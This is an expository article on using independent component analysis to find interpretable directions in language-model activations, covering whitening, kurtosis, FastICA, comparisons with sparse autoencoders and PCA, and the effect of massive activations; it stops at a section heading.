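# Independent component analysis of language-model activations

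## What is being decomposed, and why look for special directions in it?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that treats each observation in a dataset as a point in a space of many dimensions and looks for the directions along which the points' distribution is least like a Gaussian bell curve. When ICA is applied to a language model, each observation is a vector of numbers that the model computes while predicting the next word. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

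### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

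$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention module has added its share. This running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs below have written to it.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token position. It consists of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models. Since attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the same word has different activations in different sentences. ICA and competing methods decompose a table of activations with one row per token. For a million tokens at one layer of Pythia-70M, the table has a million rows and 512 columns.

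A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, and the projection of an activation $h$ on a direction $v$ is their dot product, $z = v \cdot h$. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and of 0 on the direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting a million activations on one direction gives a million numbers. An investigator can then look up which tokens have the highest projections, or draw a histogram of the projections.

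The reason to expect anything intelligible from such a list is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Its current popularity dates from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature here is a property of the input (the word begins with "w", the passage is in French) that researchers think the model represents by a direction. If they are right about a given feature, the activation's projection onto that direction measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour to match. In the best-known example, which predates transformers, some sets of word vectors have "king" minus "queen" close to "man" minus "woman", so the shared difference can serve as a direction for gender.

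Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies of this kind on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. There are good counterexamples to the strong version, such as transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

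In one case from the survey, researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board state from its activations with linear probes, classifiers that work by projecting on a fitted direction. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Whether a property looked linear depended on how the experimenters had defined it. ICA uses no labels, so no one has to guess the right definition beforehand, but someone has to work out afterwards what each of its directions responds to.

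### Coordinates and superposition

The easiest directions to examine are the coordinate axes, which correspond to the 512 or 1,024 numbers in each activation. Elhage and colleagues note that it would be convenient if each neuron matched one clean feature of the input, but there is little reason to expect this in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates a special status, but the residual stream has no such operation. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the relevant computation unchanged, so a feature could just as well lie between the axes as along one of them.

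Many coordinates are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the residual-stream coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activation. A direction they learned from the data, which was not aligned with any one axis, responded mostly to apostrophes.

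Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemanticity. On this account, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is possible because each feature is rarely active. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with others. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

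If five features are stored as directions spaced evenly around a circle, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. The false reading on the other two features is −0.81, which a network can remove by setting negative values to zero. This interference does little damage if the features are seldom active together. It is also much smaller in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment in which a model can store exponentially many features and still recover them with linear probes. In that treatment, storing a feature as a direction does not guarantee that a linear probe can read it.

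Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons, and that the methods usually thought to undo superposition can find interpretable directions even without superposition. Whether the hypothesis is true matters a great deal for ICA, because ICA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. If a model represents tens of thousands of features in 1,024 dimensions, ICA cannot give each its own component. At best it would recover some of them, or blends of them.

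### Variance and learned dictionaries

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical way to choose better axes. It subtracts the mean activation and finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of largest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on until the dimensions run out. The calculation is quick and exact, and the first $k$ directions reconstruct the data with a smaller squared error than any other $k$ directions. But variance is a poor guide to meaning. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, at strength 10, has a variance of about 0.1, so PCA would rank it below a meaningless direction with a variance of 1. PCA also requires its directions to be perpendicular, and features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

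A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops both constraints. It is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary is usually overcomplete: it has more entries than the activation has dimensions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes a non-negative strength for each of $F$ entries, and a decoder then adds up the corresponding directions in proportion to those strengths:

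$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, rescaled in the same way across the whole data set, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder vectors $w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the directions that researchers interpret.

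Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\|.$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the sum penalises activity in the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A count of active entries would measure sparsity more directly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its vectors, without becoming any sparser. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.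 In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Heavy tails as a signal

Such dictionaries take a lot of data and computation to train, and each one is specific to one place in one model. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It required between 4 and 16 billion training tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They therefore ask how much interpretable structure one can read from the shape of the activation distribution before training a dictionary.

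Their starting point is that many useful directions are selective, meaning that the projection is small on most tokens and large on a few. A projection onto a random direction sums many unrelated contributions, so its distribution tends towards a bell curve. A selective direction should therefore be identifiable from the histogram of its projections, without reading the text. In support, Liu and Han observe that projections onto the decoder directions of public SAEs are markedly less Gaussian than projections onto random directions, although the SAE loss has no term for Gaussianity.

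The usual yardstick is excess kurtosis. For projections $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with mean $\bar{z}$ it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i - \bar{z})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i - \bar{z})^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

Subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution 0. A Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's, has an excess kurtosis of 3. A uniform distribution, which has no tails, has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. The fourth power weights extreme values heavily. A token one standard deviation from the mean contributes 1 to the average, while a token ten standard deviations away contributes 10,000. A projection with positive excess kurtosis is called heavy-tailed.

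Suppose the rare feature that PCA ranked so low is active at strength 10 on one token in a thousand, on top of independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The feature raises the variance of the projection only from 1 to 1.1, which is easy to overlook, but it raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 8.2.

A high kurtosis does not by itself show that a direction represents a concept, since a few extreme activations can produce one just as readily. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026), a general statistics paper, lists clusters, outlying observations and tail events among the things that a large value may indicate. The measure also favours rare properties. A property that exactly half of all tokens share, with no noise, would give a projection with two equal clusters and an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, so a search for heavy tails alone would miss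 it however meaningful it was. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's weights instead of its activations, maximising kurtosis to find directions on the reasoning that a Gaussian is the least interesting shape.

Researchers applied ICA to natural images in the 1990s and later to brain scans, and found interpretable components in both. Studies of word embeddings followed in the 2020s. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues included ICA among the baselines for their SAEs. It mostly performed poorly, and interest in it for language models remained slight. Liu and Han returned to ICA in June 2026 with a fitting procedure adapted to modern activations, and they attribute much of its poor reputation to unsuitable software. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with substantial room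 for development. Most of the direct evidence on current models comes from Liu and Han's preprint.

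## How does ICA find directions that variance cannot?

ICA starts from an assumption about how the data arose. In their tutorial *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) define it through a latent-variable model, in which every observed number is a weighted sum of hidden quantities, the sources, and the sources are statistically independent of one another. Once the mean has been subtracted from the data, the model is

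$$x = As = \sum_j a_j s_j .$$

For a language model, $x$ is the activation at one token. The source $s_j$ would be the strength of some property at that token, and the column $a_j$ of the mixing matrix $A$ would be the direction that the property adds to the residual stream. An investigator observes only $x$, at many tokens, and must work out both $A$ and $s$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) uses the usual example of two loudspeakers playing different pieces of music while two microphones each record a blend. The task is to recover the pieces without knowing how the room mixed them.

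Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. The two coordinates of a random point on a circle are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero.

ICA cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling $a_j$ and halving $s_j$ leaves $x$ unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of both or listing the sources in another order. By convention, every source has a variance of 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign or order. The standard theory also assumes that $A$ is square and invertible, so that there are exactly as many sources as dimensions. Superposition would violate this assumption.

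### Whitening

Suppose that two independent sources, each with a Laplace distribution of variance 1, add to a two-dimensional activation along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance of the data depends on $A$ alone:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = A\,\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]A^\top = AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

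PCA returns the eigenvectors of this matrix. The first is (0.894, 0.447), with a variance of 1.6, and the second is (−0.447, 0.894), with a variance of 0.4. Neither is a source direction. The first principal component lies halfway between $a_1$ and $a_2$ because the two sources together contribute the most variance in that direction.

ICA uses the same eigenvectors for a different purpose. Write the covariance as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, with the eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Whitening projects each activation on the eigenvectors and divides each projection by its standard deviation:

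$$z = Kx, \qquad K = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top, \qquad K\Sigma K^\top = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top\,(U\Lambda U^\top)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2} = I.$$

The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. In terms of the sources, $z = (KA)s$, and

$$(KA)(KA)^\top = K(AA^\top)K^\top = K\Sigma K^\top = I.$$

A square matrix whose product with its own transpose is the identity is orthogonal, which means that it can only rotate or reflect. In the example,

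$$KA = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

a turn of 45 degrees. The two source directions were 53 degrees apart in the original space, and whitening has made them perpendicular. Only the angle of the turn is still unknown.

After whitening, every direction has a variance of exactly 1, so PCA cannot rank them, and any further rotation leaves the covariance equal to the identity. In 512 dimensions, the mixing matrix has 262,144 entries. The covariance supplies 131,328 constraints on them, and the remaining 130,816 degrees of freedom all belong to the rotation. Any method that uses only variances and correlations therefore leaves about half of the matrix's degrees of freedom undetermined.

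### Why the sources must not be Gaussian

The missing rotation has to come from the shape of the data cloud, but that shape gives no information about it when the sources are all Gaussian. The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with unit variance is proportional to $e^{-\|s\|^2/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud is round. If $Q$ is any rotation, the sources $Qs$ are also independent standard Gaussians, and mixing them with $AQ^\top$ produces the same activations as mixing $s$ with $A$, so no amount of data can distinguish $A$ from $AQ^\top$.

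With non-Gaussian sources the ambiguity almost disappears. The classical theorem goes back to Comon's work of 1994. Forré states it for two representations of the same data, each with an invertible mixing matrix and independent, non-constant sources. If at most one source in one of the representations is Gaussian, then the two mixing matrices satisfy

$$A^{(2)} = A^{(1)}P\Lambda',$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda'$ rescales them. Once all sources have mean zero and unit variance, the entries of $\Lambda'$ can only be +1 or −1. The sources are then unique except for their order and their signs.

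An older result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, explains why. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose we rotate the true sources and get a second set that is also independent. Each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of the new sources, because any source that appears in two of them must be Gaussian. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, because once all the other directions in the whitened space are known, only one perpendicular direction is left. With two Gaussian sources, a plane is left, and any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane gives independent sources.

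A variable can have an excess kurtosis of zero without being Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a variable that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values $a$ and $-a$ with probability 1/6 each. Such sources are identifiable in principle, because the theorem does not involve kurtosis, but a search that relied on kurtosis would miss them.

### Why mixtures look more Gaussian

The theorem guarantees a unique answer but gives no procedure for finding it. ICA finds it by using the fact that sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts, which is also the idea behind the central limit theorem. One can calculate this effect exactly using kurtosis.

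Take two independent sources with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis $k$. In the whitened space, a direction at angle $t$ from the first source gives the projection $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$, which also has a variance of 1. In the expansion of $y^4$, every term that contains an odd power of a source averages to zero. Since $\mathbb{E}[s_j^4] = k + 3$, what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[y^4] = (k+3)\cos^4 t + 6\cos^2 t\,\sin^2 t + (k+3)\sin^4 t .$$

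The terms without $k$ add up to $3(\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t)^2 = 3$. Subtracting 3 therefore leaves

$$\kappa(t) = k\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

For Laplace sources, $k = 3$, so the excess kurtosis is 3 at 0 degrees, where the projection is a pure source. It falls to about 1.9 at 30 degrees and to its minimum of 1.5 at 45 degrees, then rises back to 3 at 90 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, the principal components sit at 45 degrees from both sources once the data are whitened, so they are the two most mixed directions.

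The same calculation works for any number of sources. If a unit vector weights them by $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the excess kurtosis of the projection is $\sum_j w_j^4 k_j$. An equal mix of $m$ sources, each with excess kurtosis $k$, has weights of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so its excess kurtosis is $m \cdot k/m^2 = k/m$. For 512 Laplace sources that is about 0.006, too close to zero to notice in a histogram. A random direction in a large space mixes the sources in roughly this way, so its excess kurtosis is also close to zero even when the sources are heavy-tailed.

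Forré proves that no projection can have a larger absolute excess kurtosis than the most extreme source, and that only the direction of that source, or of another equally extreme one, reaches this maximum. The directions of the other sources are local maxima. The argument also applies to light-tailed sources. For example, an equal mix of two uniform sources has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, compared with −1.2 for each source alone.

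### Measuring non-Gaussianity with log-cosh

Kurtosis makes the algebra easy, but a few extreme tokens can dominate it. A more general measure of distance from a Gaussian is negentropy. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the shortfall

$$J(y) = H(y_{\text{Gauss}}) - H(y)$$

is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Calculating it exactly would require the whole density of $y$ for every candidate direction. FastICA, the usual algorithm for fitting ICA, dates from 1997 and uses an approximation that needs only one average:

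$$J(y) \approx c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G(y)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u .$$

Here $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $c$ is a positive constant and $G$ is the contrast function. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be made into a contrast function, including functions that are robust to outliers. Log-cosh behaves like $u^2/2$ near zero and like $|u|$ minus a constant far from it. With this function, a token ten standard deviations from the mean counts about 21 times as much as a token at one standard deviation, compared with 10,000 times with the fourth power.

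The sign of this contrast is easy to get wrong because heavy tails lower the mean of $\log\cosh y$. At zero mean and unit variance, the mean of $\log\cosh y$ is about 0.375 for a Gaussian variable, 0.338 for a Laplace variable and 0.401 for a uniform one. The function $\log\cosh y$ is concave in $y^2$, and the average of $y^2$ is fixed at 1, so spreading out the squared values, with many near zero and a few very large, lowers the mean of the function. For the three-point variable with zero excess kurtosis, that mean is 0.357, which differs from the Gaussian value, so log-cosh can detect this variable where kurtosis fails.

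Liu and Han write their objective as maximising the mean of $G$, summed over components, where $G$ is "the standard log-cosh contrast". Read literally, that formula would favour the lightest tails, and for two Laplace sources it would select the 45-degree mixtures, the worst possible answer. The formula makes sense as shorthand for pushing the mean of $G$ as far as possible from its Gaussian value, in either direction. Forré's treatment of maximum likelihood makes the sign explicit. It uses $-\tanh$ as the derivative of the log-density of a hyperbolic secant distribution, which is heavy-tailed, with an excess kurtosis of 2. Assuming such sources therefore means maximising the mean of $-\log\cosh$.

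### The FastICA iteration

For a single unit vector $w$ in the whitened space, the mean of $G(w^\top z)$ is stationary when its gradient, $\mathbb{E}[z\,g(w^\top z)]$, points along $w$ itself. Here $g$ is the derivative of $G$, which for log-cosh is $\tanh$. Newton's method would solve this condition, but every step would require inverting the matrix $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top g'(w^\top z)]$. FastICA replaces this matrix with $\mathbb{E}[g'(w^\top z)]\,I$, a reasonable approximation for whitened data because $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$. After simplification, a step consists of

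$$w^+ = \mathbb{E}[z\,g(w^\top z)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w^\top z)]\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w^+}{\|w^+\|},$$

with averages over the data in place of the expectations. There is no learning rate to tune.

The speed of the method is easiest to see with the kurtosis contrast, where $g(u) = u^3$. Let $q_j$ be the weight that $w$ gives to source $j$. Substituting into the update and using independence, the new weight before rescaling is

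$$q_j^+ = k_j\,q_j^3 .$$

Each step cubes the weights. If two sources are equally heavy-tailed and the starting direction is 30 degrees from the first, the ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.577. One step reduces it to 0.192, the next to 0.007 and the third to less than one millionth. A starting direction at exactly 45 degrees would not move, because the ratio is 1 and cubing leaves it unchanged. FastICA therefore starts from random directions instead of from the principal components.

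If $k_j$ is negative, the weight changes sign at every step, but $w$ still points along the same line. The iteration can therefore converge to light-tailed as well as heavy-tailed sources, which fits the reading of the objective as an extremum. It cannot converge to a Gaussian source, because there the two terms of the update cancel exactly for any smooth $g$, and the step returns the zero vector.

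To find all components, one could extract them one at a time and keep each new direction perpendicular to those already found. Errors in the early directions would then pass to the later ones. Liu and Han use the parallel variant, which updates every row of a matrix $W$ at once. Left to themselves, several rows could converge on the same source, so after every round the algorithm makes the rows perpendicular again with symmetric orthogonalisation:

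$$W \leftarrow (WW^\top)^{-1/2}\,W .$$

Symmetric orthogonalization replaces $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix and treats all rows equally. If two rows are 53 degrees apart, it rotates each by 18.5 degrees to make them perpendicular. A one-at-a-time scheme would leave the first row in place and rotate the second by 37 degrees.

The algorithm stops when the rows have stopped moving. The usual measure of movement for row $j$ is

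$$1 - |w_j^{\text{new}} \cdot w_j^{\text{old}}|,$$

which is zero when the row points along the same line as before. The absolute value is there because a mere change of sign does not matter. A conventional implementation waits until the largest movement among all rows falls below a threshold, so a single restless row can keep the whole fit from finishing. Liu and Han record the movement separately for each component, under the name LIM.

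### Reading and writing directions

FastICA returns a rotation of the whitened data, but an investigator wants directions in the space of the activations. Liu and Han distinguish two maps:

$$R = WK, \qquad D = R^\dagger .$$

The reading map $R$ turns a centred activation $x$ into component scores, $s = Rx$. Row $j$ of $R$ is the reading direction of component $j$. The writing map $D$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, which is the ordinary inverse when there are as many components as dimensions. Column $j$ of $D$ is the writing direction of component $j$. Adding it to an activation raises that component's score by 1 without changing the others. Reading and writing directions need not have length 1.

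In the two-dimensional example, a perfect fit recovers the writing directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reading directions are the rows of the inverse of $A$:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reading and writing directions of the first component are 37 degrees apart. Each reading direction has to be perpendicular to the other component's writing direction, or activity in the other component would change the score. For example, if $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the activation is $2a_1 + a_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$. Its dot product with $a_1$ is 2.6, which overestimates $s_1$ because $a_1$ overlaps with $a_2$. Its dot product with the first component's reading direction is $2.6 - 0.6 = 2$, the correct score.

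An intervention can go wrong in the same way if it adds the reading direction instead of $a_1$. Adding $a_1$ to the activation raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) raises the first score by about 1.56 but lowers the second by about 0.94, so someone trying to strengthen one property would nearly cancel the other.

The two maps determine each other through the covariance. Because $K\Sigma K^\top = I$, the writing map is

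$$D = \Sigma R^\top .$$

Each writing direction is the covariance matrix times the corresponding reading direction, so choosing one fixes the other. The two directions point along the same line only if the reading direction is an eigenvector of the covariance, that is, a principal component. An SAE also has separate vectors for reading and writing, its encoder and decoder weights, but it learns both by training rather than computing one from the other.

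Liu and Han use the reading map for any task that depends on when a component is active, such as finding its top tokens, annotating it or training a probe on its scores. They use the writing map for interventions and for comparisons with SAE decoder directions. They fit ICA to activations of unit length, so both maps apply to that normalised space, and an edit made with $D$ must account for the normalisation.

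### When the sources are not independent

In their textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja say that ICA differs from other methods because it looks for components that are both independent and non-Gaussian. FastICA measures only non-Gaussianity. It keeps the components uncorrelated through whitening and orthogonalisation, but its iteration does not check whether they are independent.

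The independence that ICA assumes is implausible for language. If a passage is in French, the token "le" is far more likely, and if it is computer code, both French and "le" are less likely. If the properties behind activations depend on each other in this way, there may be no rotation that produces independent components. ICA still returns a full set of directions, chosen because the activations' projections onto them are far from Gaussian.

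Those directions are the best available in the sense that they minimize the dependence between components. Mutual information measures the total dependence of a set of components, and equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. A rotation does not change the joint entropy, so it can reduce mutual information only by lowering the sum of the separate entropies. When all variances equal 1, this is the same as raising the sum of the negentropies. The rotation with the largest total negentropy therefore leaves the components least dependent, even if some dependence remains. FastICA only approximates negentropy and can stop at a local extremum, so it comes close to this rotation but is not guaranteed to find it.

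Sometimes the least dependent rotation means nothing at all. Suppose that each data point is a vector of independent standard Gaussians multiplied by the square root of a random number $V$, shared by all coordinates and drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because a large $V$ makes all of them large together. From the fourth-cumulant formula in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* it follows that the projection on any unit vector has an excess kurtosis of

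$$\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathbb{E}[V]^2} = 3,$$

the same value as a pure Laplace source. Every direction is equally heavy-tailed, so none is special. FastICA would still return a set of axes, but chance fluctuations in the sample would determine which. Dividing every vector by its own length, as Liu and Han do before fitting, removes a shared factor of this kind.

The outcome can change if $V$ also shifts the mean along some fixed direction. If the Gaussian part is also equally spread in all directions, the paper shows that under suitable conditions the excess kurtosis peaks along the direction of the shift. A search for heavy tails would then find a real axis of the data, even though the coordinates share $V$ and the data do not come from independent sources. A heavy-tailed component can therefore reflect real structure in the data without being an independent source.

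### Independence or sparsity? The dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists argued over the same issue before anyone applied ICA to language models. They use ICA to split functional MRI recordings of brain activity into spatial maps of regions that are active together. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) claimed that the two most widely used algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work well on such data because they handle sparse components effectively, and that independence contributes little to their success. They concluded that better tools should be based on mathematical properties other than independence.

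Some of the evidence came from artificial images. Each source was an image with a rectangular box of active pixels on a background, and the pixel values were drawn at random from one distribution inside the box and another outside it. Moving the boxes changed how much the two sources depended on each other, and enlarging them made the sources less sparse. Both algorithms separated the sources well when the boxes were small, including in a case where the sources were somewhat dependent. Both failed when the boxes were medium or large, roughly regardless of their position.

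Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that changing the box size had changed the shape of the source distribution as well as its sparsity. With medium and large boxes, the active and background pixels formed a two-peaked distribution with excess kurtosis close to zero, but the standard settings of both algorithms assume a single peak with heavy tails. To isolate this effect, they drew independent sources with the same distributions as in the original experiment, added a case with very large boxes, and averaged over 100 sets of sources, each with a different random mixing matrix. The table shows their separation error, which ranges from 0 (perfect recovery) to 1, and they count values below 0.1 as good.

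| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy-tailed setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA's error varied with the kurtosis of the sources. It did best on the very large boxes, which had the highest kurtosis of the four cases and the lowest sparsity by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that can adapt to distributions with light tails and several peaks, succeeded in all four cases. The sources were independent in every case, so FastICA failed on the medium and large boxes because it was poorly suited to their distributions.

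The reply also examined an example in which Daubechies and colleagues had described the sources as Gaussian and sparse. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source followed a mixture of two Gaussian distributions with different variances, which is not itself Gaussian. The two sources had excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5, so standard ICA should be able to separate them. If the sources had been Gaussian, separating them would have required something other than independence and non-Gaussianity.

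The reply convincingly shows that sparsity, as the original paper measured it, does not explain when FastICA works. But that measure treats the background level as zero. When the active box is very large, almost every pixel is active and the few background pixels are the exceptions. Such an image is sparse if measured from the level that most pixels share, and Calhoun and colleagues show that the measure changes with the choice of zero. A heavy-tailed source with rare, large departures from its usual value is close to what most people mean by a sparse source.

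The reply's experiments cannot fully support the claim in its title. All four cases in the table used independent sources, so they could not show whether FastICA follows independence or non-Gaussianity when the two conflict. Calhoun and colleagues also accept that ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not strictly independent, and say the field already knew this. A successful separation is therefore weak evidence that the sources were independent, in brain scans or in language models.

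## What do row normalization and whitening do to activations?

In raw activations, a few tokens have much longer vectors than the rest, and a few directions hold most of the variance. Liu and Han add row normalization to the standard ICA procedure to even out the vector lengths. Whitening, which is part of every ICA fit, evens out the variance across directions.

### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, take far larger values than the others. On certain tokens these values become extreme and are called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) summarises earlier findings that early MLPs write these values, that the values can be mostly independent of the input, and that they help create attention sinks. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in a passage, that receive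 a lot of attention from later tokens.

The massive activations in a layer point in nearly the same direction, so that direction becomes the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the total variance at the middle layer of several models, using Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They then refitted PC1 twice, first without the first position of each passage, and then also without any remaining special tokens (markers that a tokenizer adds to text).

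| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, almost all of the imbalance comes from the first position. In Qwen and the two Pythia models, it also comes from tokens elsewhere in the text, but still from very few of them. At layer 7 of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

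The share also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M it is 5% in the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% after layers 3 to 5, then drops to 45% after layer 10. The model's final normalization reduces it to 6%. In untrained copies it stays near 4 or 5% throughout, so training produces the imbalance.

First positions make up a smaller fraction of longer passages, which lowers PC1's share of the variance further. In another measurement on Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% in chunks of 512 and 33% in contexts of 2,049. Liu and Han sampled their activations from documents of up to 1,024 tokens, so the table's figures probably overstate the imbalance in their data.

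PC1 contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and reviews by sentiment. Classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 79 to 86% accuracy, and removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers that used PC1 alone reached only 38 to 40%. The models still depend on PC1, since fixing its coefficient at the average value raised Llama's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Setting each token's coefficient to the average for its position did not raise Llama's loss, which suggests that in Llama the coefficient matters but is nearly the same in every text at a given position.

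### How unequal lengths create heavy tails

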